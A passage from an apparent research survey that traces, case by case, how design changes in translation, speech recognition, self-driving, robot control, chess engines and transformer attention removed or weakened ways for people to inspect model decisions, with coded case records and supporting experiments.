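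These pictures are a weaker way to inspect a model than a formula. They only show what activated a unit on particular images, and somebody still has to interpret them. They can also mislead, since Guided Backpropagation, which developed from this technique, failed the randomization test described earlier. But with more effort, people can still get some of the same information from them, so "weakened" is a better code than "lost". Later researchers measured how many units people could name.

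Within a year of AlexNet's publication, Zeiler and Fergus also wrote that nobody clearly understood why these networks performed so well. This is a general complaint about networks, so it does not count as noticing the loss.

| Case record | Image descriptors to convolutional features |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy (broad class) |
| Handle before | Measurements defined by a known formula |
| Effect | Weakened |
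| Noticed at the time | Not clearly |
| Recovered | Partly, through visualisation from 2013 |

### From phrase tables to neural translation

Phrase-based translation programs stored the translations they had learned in a phrase table. An entry might pair the German "um dich herum" with the English "around you" and include estimates of how likely each was to be translated as the other. When a translation was wrong, an engineer could see which entries the program had used and correct or delete a bad one.

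People could look up entries in the table, as in a dictionary, but it was too long to read through. A 30-word sentence contains 189 stretches of one to seven words, and the largest English–Spanish training collection in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) had 385.7 million English words. An entry also didn't fully explain a choice of words, because the program scored how fluent the output was and how far it had moved phrases as well. A bad translation could therefore come from the balance between these scores.

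Neural systems replaced all this with a single network. Koehn and Knowles compared the two approaches using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. With all the training data, the neural system scored 31.1. The phrase-based system scored 28.4, or 30.4 with additional text in the target language. With 1/1,024 of the data, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. People adopted neural translation because it was more accurate when there was enough data.

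Koehn and Knowles add a seventh challenge, which they did not test, to the six in their title. They write that neural systems are "much less interpretable" and that the reasons for a choice of words are "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

Their examples also show that readers lost a warning they could see without looking inside the program. Untranslated words had served as a sign of failure, and the neural systems often gave no such sign. They trained both kinds of system on unrelated kinds of text, then gave them a German sentence meaning "Look around you". A phrase-based system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously a failure. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but unrelated to the original. In another test, the phrase-based system left a German verb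 for "closed in on" untranslated, whereas the neural one produced a sentence in which the police had "stabbed" the man.

Researchers have tried several replacements for the phrase table. Attention weights can roughly show which input word produced which output word, though they agreed with a standard alignment program from 14.9% to 78.0% of the time, depending on the languages. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes heat maps that show which input words mattered most while treating the network as a black box. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a separate review, lists methods for tracing errors back to the training data and for controlling a translation by changing the activations of important neurons. These methods recover parts of what the phrase table offered, but none lets an engineer correct one entry and know that nothing else will change.

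Koehn and Knowles published their warning in June 2017, 33 months after the first paper on the attention-based design that nearly everyone adopted. That is too late under the two-year rule, but the case is close, because the warning came within a year of Google's switch to neural translation, early enough to matter to most users.

| Case record | Phrase tables to neural translation |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy (broad class) |
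| Handle before | Phrase entries that engineers could look up and edit |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Late: 33 months after the design, one year after wide use |
| Recovered | Partly, through several separate methods |

### From pronunciation dictionaries to end-to-end speech recognition

A traditional speech recogniser worked in stages. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, were in a recording. A pronunciation dictionary linked sequences of phonemes to words, and a language model chose the most likely sequence of words. If the recogniser never recognised the name "Siobhan", an engineer could look it up in the dictionary and, if the entry followed the spelling, change it to something like "shi-vawn". If the entry was already right, the fault had to be in another stage.

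An end-to-end recogniser turns sound into letters or words with one network. In Manning's description of end-to-end learning, the researcher chooses an architecture and an objective, and training organises everything in between. This saves people from writing dictionaries and building each stage separately. But if the network transcribes "Siobhan" wrongly, the engineer has no dictionary entry to correct, and may need to collect recordings of the name and retrain the network, or add a separate list of names to favour.

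It is hard to tell how much accuracy this change added. Manning cites a 2015 Google announcement that a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, had cut voicemail transcription errors by 49%. Such a network can also serve as the acoustic model in a staged system that keeps the dictionary. The figure shows that neural networks are valuable for speech, but not that the improvement required giving up the dictionary.

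Even the staged system was only partly readable. Its acoustic model was statistical, and engineers could not tell directly from its many learned parameters why it output one phoneme instead of another. With the end-to-end network, they lost the outputs between stages, which they could compare with what a person heard. They can still run a separate program to label the phonemes in a recording, but those labels don't show how the end-to-end network arrived at its mistake.

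Evidence that anyone noticed this at the time is also weak. Manning quotes the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who said in 2014 that he doubted that combining huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures" was the way forward for language. Jordan was discussing whether the approach would succeed for language processing in general, and did not mention losing phonemes or dictionaries.

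| Case record | Staged to end-to-end speech recognition |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy and saving labour (broad class) |
| Handle before | Phoneme guesses and an editable pronunciation dictionary |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Not clearly |
| Recovered | Partly, by labelling phonemes with a separate program |

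## Papers as evidence: from explicit planning to end-to-end policies

Engineers have also merged the control stages of cars and other moving machines into end-to-end policies. An end-to-end policy is a single learned model that turns raw input, such as camera images, directly into actions. If a car that runs on one hits a cyclist, investigators have less evidence to help them find out why.

### From driving modules to one network

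The 2017 survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the leading driving systems of its time as collections of separate models. Some detected signs, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians, and others found the lanes or tracked road users. Further programs then predicted where those road users would go, planned a path and converted it into steering and braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a cyclist starts to cross the road ahead. A staged system might produce these outputs:

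| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Detect | Cyclist 30 m ahead and 3 m to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.5 m/s |
| Predict | Cyclist will be in the car's path from 2.0 to 3.3 seconds from now |
| Plan | Stop within 20 m, because the car would otherwise arrive after 3 seconds |
| Control | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |

If the car hits the cyclist, an investigator can compare each line of the log with the video. If the log puts the cyclist in the right place but gives the speed as zero, the fault is probably in the speed estimate. If the speed is also right but the plan was to carry on, the planner is at fault. With an end-to-end network, the log contains only the images and a command not to brake. The network may have failed to detect the cyclist, detected the cyclist but not the movement, or learned to drive as if cyclists will give way, and the log would look the same in all three cases.

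End-to-end driving dates to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a car on public roads. The current line of work began at the chip company NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a convolutional network trained on about 72 hours of human driving. The network had only 250,000 parameters and controlled only the steering. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

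The team mainly wanted to avoid choosing features such as lane markings by hand and writing rules about them. They also expected better performance and smaller systems. In their paper, they acknowledge that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection "for ease of human interpretation", but argue that this does not guarantee the best driving. They add that nobody could cleanly separate the part of the network that recognised the road from the part that steered, and call for better ways to visualise the network's internal processing.

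A year later, the team published a method for finding the parts of an image that influence the network's steering (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*). It averages the activations in each layer and multiplies these averages together from the last layer back to the image. This highlights the regions that activated the network strongly at every layer, such as lane lines or the bottoms of parked cars. To test the method, the team shifted only the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background.

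That is better support than many saliency maps have, although the team first widened each highlighted region by 30 pixels, so the test would not reveal small errors of position. The map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it interprets them. If the map highlighted the cyclist, the investigator could probably rule out a failure to detect the cyclist, but could not choose between the other two explanations.

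### What the car companies kept

Tesla made the best-known switch in version 12 of its driving software. One network for city streets replaced over 300,000 lines of code, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout," Elon Musk said in a demonstration that InsideEVs covered. Tesla made the same switch for motorway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

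Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the company had used a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla's engineers knew they were giving up this advantage, but they abandoned the approach because human values proved hard to write down as code.

Competitors had objected before the release. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) considered how fast a car should pass a row of parked vehicles when a child might run out. They argued that the way a car balances safety against usefulness must be transparent so that society can regulate it, and they doubted that regulators could dictate an end-to-end system's exact behaviour. Both work for Mobileye, which sells a rival technology, but their objection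 is specific enough to count as evidence that they noticed the loss.

Tesla's network can still produce readable outputs. According to an unofficial summary by Sawyer Merritt of a talk by Elluswamy, engineers can have it output objects, road boundaries and traffic lights, or an explanation in words. These outputs do not control the car. The research model in *OccVLA* (2025) can map the occupied space around the car, but can skip this step while driving. Such a model could correctly identify a moving cyclist and still fail to brake, and engineers could not tell why from that output.

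Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has merged many small modules into a few large ones but rejects using a single network. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design whose parts exchange learned embeddings. The model also outputs named objects and road elements so that other software can check its decisions during the drive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can stop the car from following it. Readable outputs can therefore help block an action that would cause a crash, but they are less useful for explaining a crash because much of the information behind the car's actions travels through embeddings.

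A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios pointed out that strict standards also favour the company with the longest head start.

The rest of the industry is divided. Wayve, a British company, trains one model for the whole driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Mobileye still uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting, as its *Compound AI* (2025) explains. GM's *Compound AI* proposes adding structure back to end-to-end learning because engineers find the pure version hard to interpret and validate. Motional has worked with MIT on a network whose actions depend only on readable, named concepts, such as "Close to Cyclist", though somebody still has to check that the concept responds to cyclists and not to something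 that often appears near them.

### Whether written reasons steer the car

Some newer driving models write a reason before they choose a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) might write that the car should slow down because a cyclist is about to cross. The part that plans the path then uses this text along with camera data. On difficult cases, planning was up to 12% more accurate than in a version that produced only paths, and the whole process took 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA also designed a training reward of 1 when the stated manoeuvre matched the path and 0 otherwise. On a product page, NVIDIA promotes this kind of model as a way to "audit exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision".

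Experiments do not support that promise. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four models had written and had each model plan again from the same images. One edit reversed or otherwise changed the written decision, and another deleted the text. Any rewording might change a model's plan slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images. The table gives the average change in the planned path.

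| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. The two Alpamayo models responded to changes in meaning, but the largest effect was only a fifth of that from blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and a good driver would also ignore a false description of a road in plain view. Still, text that a model ignores does not explain the model's behavior.

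Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes, although rewriting its text had little effect on its path. Its reasons therefore usually described the path accurately but did little to determine it, probably because the text and the path both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons matched its path in only 71 of 155 cases, about what guessing would give. The test may be too harsh on small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left of where it started.

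Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the chain of thought barely changed planning scores, but removing information about the car's motion and route reduced them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for the altered scenes.

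This change is recorded as "lost" because a pure end-to-end design does not have to compute any named quantity between the image and the action. A reader who gives more weight to Tesla's extra outputs could reasonably choose "weakened". The starting date is 2016 because ALVINN did not lead to wide adoption.

| Case record | Driving modules to one network |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy and saving labour (broad class) |
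| Handle before | Named objects, predictions and plans that passed between stages |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by NVIDIA's team in 2016; Mobileye objected in 2023, before Tesla's release |
| Recovered | Partly, through extra outputs and separate safety checks |

### From written plans to direct robot control

In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, which planned a robot's work in words. A language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and a second model scored how likely the skill was to succeed at that moment. The system multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest result. If someone asked for help with a spill, "find a sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and "pick up the sponge" 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 because no sponge is within reach. If the robot fetched a cup instead, an engineer could see which score was wrong.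 The arm movements within each step still came from a learned program that gave no explanation for them.

RT-2, from Google DeepMind in 2023, handles the whole task with one vision-language-action model that takes an image and an instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA, a later model of this type, outputs seven tokens per step, each standing for one of 256 levels of movement, rotation or grip. If the arm reaches for a hammer after being asked for a screwdriver, the tokens don't show whether the model confused the tools or misread the request. Researchers adopted the design because it was simple and worked better with unfamiliar objects and instructions.

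In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) restored explicit planning to an end-to-end policy by training OpenVLA to write out a plan, the current sub-task, the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects before each action. On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 44% to 66%, and from 30% to 64% with the camera in an unfamiliar position. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48% in both settings, so naming positions and movements helped too.

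The text also helped people find mistakes. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. People could also correct the reasoning. On three hard tasks with an average success rate of 32%, a person interrupted once with advice such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match. Success rose by 48 percentage points. Models without written reasoning gained less from the same help, which suggests that this robot's text influenced its actions. But the advice also contained new information, so the test does not show that the model's own text caused its earlier failures. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

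The model ran more slowly because it had to produce 350 tokens per step instead of seven. Reusing the higher-level parts of the text for five steps made it only 24% faster.

### Compressing the text into hidden states

Researchers have since used latent reasoning to try to keep the accuracy and avoid the delay. In latent reasoning, the model reasons in its internal numbers instead of in text. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a robot model whose training gradually replaces written steps with hidden ones. Without direct supervision, these hidden steps can become nearly identical, so the model uses only one hidden step for each reasoning step. *LaST0* (2026) calls written reasoning interpretable, but finds it slow and poorly suited to physical detail. Its model uses hidden states that predict future images, three-dimensional shapes and robot positions, and runs at 15.4 updates per second.

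*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compared written and hidden reasoning under a similar time limit:

| Method | Average delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 92 ms | 91.2% |
| Written reasoning, cut short | 143 ms | 78.8% |
| Hidden reasoning | 144 ms | 98.3% |

The result shows why engineers would prefer hidden reasoning for a robot that cannot wait, but not that it beats a complete chain of thought, because the written version had to stop before it finished. The paper acknowledges that hidden states are less directly interpretable, and examines them with probes, which are small models used to predict known facts from those states. The probes found information about geometry and progress on the task. This shows that the information is present, but not that the robot acts on it.

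*Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that these models normally discard the hidden state once they have chosen an action. After an accident, investigators may therefore have no hidden state to probe. The paper's method reuses states from successful attempts, but to improve control rather than to explain it.

*TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model to write its reasoning, but prevents the part that chooses actions from reading what the model writes at that step. The model matched the success of a version that did read the text, with up to 3.4 times less delay. Much of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from training on it rather than from reading it when choosing an action. On tasks that need memory, the model can still use its notes from earlier steps, so those notes can affect what it does. On other tasks it can skip writing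 the text, and if someone turned the writing back on to inspect the model, that text could not have influenced the current action.

None of these hidden-state designs is used widely enough to count as a separate case. If one were, it would probably belong in the strict class, because its main purpose is to save time.

| Case record | Written robot plans to direct action |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and simplicity (broad class) |
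| Handle before | A plan in words, with a score for each possible step |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by Zawalski and colleagues, a year after RT-2 |
| Recovered | Partly, through written reasoning, which newer research is compressing again |

### Chess without a search tree

Chess shows clearly what is lost when explicit planning is removed. Conventional chess programs choose their moves by search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Nobody could read a whole search tree that large, but a program can print its main line, the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. A player who wants to know why the program didn't take a pawn can request the line after the capture and see, for example, that the program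 would lose a rook three moves later.

In 2024 DeepMind built a chess model that does not search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes it as a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to estimate the value of a position. It scores each legal move and plays the best one. An observer can still see that a move scored badly, but not which reply by the opponent lowered its score, or whether the model represented any reply at all.

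*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the model was rated 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. The strongest engines still search, so this change does not count among the thirteen. A player can give the position to one of these engines and get a line that refutes the capture. That line would show why the capture is bad, but not why the searchless model rejected it.

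## Software records: attention maps and chess evaluation

Software projects keep a dated record of every change to their code, usually with the developers' reasons, and users complain in public when something stops working. These records show how people lost two ways to inspect models: stored attention maps and Stockfish's table of scores. Attention maps came from an earlier change that gave people more to inspect.

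### From recurrent networks to self-attention

Early neural translation programs compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the program use the source sentence again for each word it produced, giving every source word a weight. They noted that displaying these weights showed how the two sentences lined up. When the program translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights linked "zone" to "Area", although the French word comes first and the English one last. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" covered both English words, because the right French article depends on the noun.

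This program still read the sentence with a recurrent network, which could compute each step only after finishing the one before. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence so that the network could process all the words of a training sentence at once. A recurrent layer needs 50 sequential steps for a 50-word sentence, while a self-attention layer needs the same small number for a sentence of any length. The smaller of their two transformers scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.36 and took about 23 times as much computation to train.

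Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for the design: less computation per layer, more work in parallel and shorter paths between distant words. They added that "as side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and printed attention maps that seemed to follow grammar and meaning. Bahdanau and colleagues' program produced one map per translation, while this transformer produces 144, eight in each of its 18 attention blocks. So a change made mainly to save training time gave people more to inspect.

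### Whether attention explains a prediction

The value of these maps depends on whether the weights show why a model gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Each model read the text with a recurrent network and then used a single attention layer to weight each position.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They scored how closely the measures' word rankings agreed, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On film reviews, attention's agreement was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either.

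The recurrent network probably caused the mismatch between the attention weights and the gradient, because it mixes information from the whole review into every position. A high weight on the position of "waste" may therefore reflect other words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradient on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix positions in every layer, so the attention maps from their later layers should have the same problem.

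In a second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the program alone. One review included the phrase "what a waste of time", and the program gave "waste" a high weight and put the chance that the review was positive at 0.01. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same 0.01, so a reader could explain the prediction differently from each map. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

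Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. The attention layer learns together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand do not come from any trained model. A typical film review also has 179 weights that together determine a single number, so many combinations will give the same result. They argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations.

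They also found that attention barely helped on some of the tasks. In sorting news articles by topic, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (which reflects both false alarms and misses) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Results from changing the weights on such a task are weak evidence about attention in general.

For the other tasks, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, although the attention maps differed less than those Jain and Wallace had made by hand. They then tested whether each set of weights helped a simple model that processed each word separately. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores.

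| Weights given to the simple model | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original model's attention | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention had clearly learned something about which words matter. But on a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can give plausible explanations, but researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful explanation for a prediction. Neither paper tested transformers.

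*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned ranking input words by attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention did not work as an explanation. However, the experiments measured trust and reliance, which cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), expected no quick resolution to the dispute over attention as an explanation.

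"Gained" is still the right code, because the weights are part of the calculation and people can read and change them, but the gain is smaller than one might expect from 144 maps.

| Case record | Recurrent networks to self-attention |
|---|---|
| Motive | Faster training in parallel (strict class) |
| Handle before | One map linking each translation to its source |
| Effect | Gained |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by the designers in 2017 |
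| Recovered | Not applicable |

### From stored maps to fused kernels

An attention map for a text of 8,000 tokens has 8,000 × 8,000 = 64 million entries, which take up 128 megabytes at two bytes each. A model with 32 layers and 32 maps per layer would need 4.1 gigabytes for one layer's maps and 131 gigabytes for all of them.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) realised that graphics chips computing attention spent most of their time moving data, not doing arithmetic. The standard method writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them again to average the values. The A100 chip they used has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory, and a much faster memory of only 192 kilobytes beside each of its 108 processors. Their paper, *FlashAttention*, used running totals, like those in the earlier three-value example, to get the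 same result without storing the attention maps.

FlashAttention combines these operations in one fused kernel, a program that runs on the graphics chip without sending intermediate results back to main memory. It works as follows:

1. Divide the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory.
2. Load a block of queries with a block of keys and values, and calculate the scores between them.
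3. For each query, find the block's largest score, m. Subtract m from every score, take the exponentials, add them up to get ℓ, and use them to average the block's values.
4. Combine m, ℓ and the average with those from earlier blocks, discard the scores, and load the next block.

Subtracting m prevents the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent. But each block may have a different m, so the program has to put the sums on the same scale before adding them:

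m_new = max(m_old, m_block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) · ℓ_old + e^(m_block − m_new) · ℓ_block

Suppose the earlier blocks gave m = 3 and ℓ = 1.5, and the next block gives m = 5 and ℓ = 1.2. The program multiplies the old sum by e⁻², or about 0.135, and adds the next block's sum to get 0.135 × 1.5 + 1.2 ≈ 1.40. It rescales the average in the same way. After the last block, the output matches that of the standard method, apart from rounding.

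For the 8,000-token text, the program saves two numbers per query for each map, or 16,000 in total, instead of 64 million weights. Training needs the weights a second time, so the program recalculates them block by block. This adds arithmetic but still saves time, as a test on the language model GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens showed:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
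| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Dao and colleagues presented not storing the attention map as a benefit. Their limitations section discusses the work of writing code for each chip and the use of several chips at once, but not people who might want to inspect the map.

Those people mostly got their maps from software libraries. Transformers, a popular library from the company Hugging Face, returns them through an option called output_attentions. The library also began using SDPA, a function that can run fused kernels, but SDPA does not support this option, according to Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*. If someone requests the maps, the library displays a warning and switches to slower "eager" code, which builds the full table.

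In December 2023, a year and a half after the FlashAttention paper, the developer fxmarty (2023) explained a similar rule for models or computers that could not run SDPA. The library would stop with an error if the user had specifically chosen SDPA, and otherwise switch to eager code. Later versions also gave an error when someone chose SDPA and asked for maps, which affected users of a text-to-speech program whose developers had left output_attentions permanently on. Before that, the setting had forced the program's most computationally demanding part to use the slow code, and a user complained about the wasted time. In January 2025, gante (2025) proposed switching to eager code without a warning when users compile a model for speed, because the warning was making compilation fail.

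Switching to the slower code to produce attention maps could also introduce errors. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected an error in the mask, which controls which positions each position can draw on. The error occurred only when someone requested maps, and developers had copied the same code from Llama into the Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo models. They added tests to check that the fast and slow code gave matching outputs. Before the fix, a map may have shown a calculation that the model did not perform in normal use.

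With the bug fixed, researchers can recover a map by running the text again with the eager code. The standard method took nearly six times as long in Dao and colleagues' test, but memory is the greater obstacle for long texts. The 131 gigabytes in the example would not fit on even the larger A100. The last token's attention weights take up only one row of each map, or about 16 megabytes in total, but getting only those rows may require custom code.

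The code for this change is therefore "moved elsewhere", although "weakened" would be reasonable for very long texts. State-space models drop attention, so they have no attention map to recalculate.

| Case record | Stored attention maps to fused kernels |
|---|---|
| Motive | Saving time and memory (strict class) |
| Handle before | Maps that the program built whenever it ran |
| Effect | Moved elsewhere |
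| Noticed at the time | Yes, in Hugging Face's documentation, just within two years |
| Recovered | Yes, by running the text again with slower code |

### From named chess terms to a neural evaluation

Stockfish's old evaluation added up scores for features that its developers had chosen and tuned by hand. The printout that Sobczyk attached to a change in June 2021 includes these terms, in units of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White:

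| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |

A player could see that White's pieces had more freedom but Black had more material and dangerous passed pawns. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a website where people could enter a position and browse the smaller scores behind each term.

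On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a neural network called NNUE, which takes basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces and outputs a single number. They reported a gain of 93 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, over 60,000 fast games, and 89 over 40,000 games with more time and processing power. A player rated 90 points above an opponent should score about 63%. The network was about twice as slow as the old evaluation, according to *Chess AI* (2021), so it did not save computation.

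The old evaluation stayed in the program for almost three more years. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a hybrid that used the old evaluation for some positions because it was faster, which gained another 20 points. People could still print the table, but the network now evaluated most of the positions that mattered. By the time the table disappeared, it was therefore a much less faithful guide to how the program evaluated positions, as the conflicting totals in Sobczyk's printout showed.

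Stockfish's developers deleted the old evaluation on 11 July 2023, according to the timestamp in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). In an explanation reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they wrote that it was probably the best of its class but no longer important to the program's strength. It made up roughly 25% of the code and had not helped to improve the network or the search, as had been hoped. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points. The developers thought the removal might lead to faster networks for simple positions, and version 16.1 included a small second network for that purpose.

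The explanation does not mention the printed table. The developers accepted a slightly weaker program in return for less code to maintain, but there is no sign that they considered giving up strength to keep the table.

Some users objected, but mostly for other reasons. In a forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a developer called amchess complained that the project's developers did not care about helping human players improve. Amchess wanted the old evaluation for a handicap mode that would play more like a person, not for its table. Another user, syzygy, replied that "the point of improving SF is indeed to improve SF" and that people could use older versions. In a GitHub discussion, *About removal of classical evaluation*, one user raised interpretability but mainly wanted a clear account of how the developers trained the network. Another thought the developers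 should have kept the classical evaluation until they could remove it without weakening the engine.

Older versions still offer the table, and a user in the forum thread *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?* (2024) noted that people can turn off the neural network in them. But the table explains the old evaluation, not the current program's. *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow* cites Stockfish's wiki for the estimate that the old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker.

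Sobczyk's change also introduced a partial replacement. The program removes each piece in turn, uses the network to evaluate the position without it, and prints the difference. In the example, one white rook was worth 6.03 pawns and the other 4.81. A player can see which rook adds more to the network's evaluation, but not whether the reason is mobility, an attack on the king or something else.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) extended this idea by removing many combinations of pieces. In one position, the method showed that a white pawn was helping Black, because without it White could have given checkmate. The method tries up to 10,000 altered positions for a tenth of a second each, so an explanation could take up to 17 minutes. Spinnato calls modern engines' scores "precise yet opaque", but wrote this more than two years after the removal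 and five years after the network arrived.

Researchers still use Stockfish's old evaluation terms to study other chess programs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) took some of its human concepts from the 2016 version of Stockfish and tested whether AlphaZero's network represented them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) used the same version, partly because chess players would recognise the terms. Such studies can show that a network contains information about king safety, but they do not restore a score calculated by adding named terms.

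| Case record | Named chess terms to a neural evaluation |
|---|---|
| Motive | Stronger play, then less code to maintain (broad class) |
| Handle before | A printed score for each named feature of a position |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Not clearly |
| Recovered | Partly, by estimating what each piece is worth |

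## Experiments on mixtures of experts and state-space models

Fused kernels changed how programs compute a transformer without changing its architecture. Mixtures of experts and state-space models save computation by replacing part of that architecture. Mixtures of experts keep attention but replace the dense feed-forward layers, which apply every weight to every token. State-space models replace attention. Researchers have tested both against the designs they replaced, so the evidence includes experiments as well as what the designers wrote.

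### How routing saves computation

Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two of them for each token. The router scores every expert by multiplying the token's activations by a learned weight matrix.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 0.6 |

The router keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. Expert 3 gets e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and expert 6 gets 0.27. If the first number in expert 3's output is 4 and the first number in expert 6's is −2, the first number in the layer's output is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2) = 2.38. The other six experts do not run, so the layer does about a quarter of the computation it would take to run all eight, but the computer still has to hold all eight in memory.

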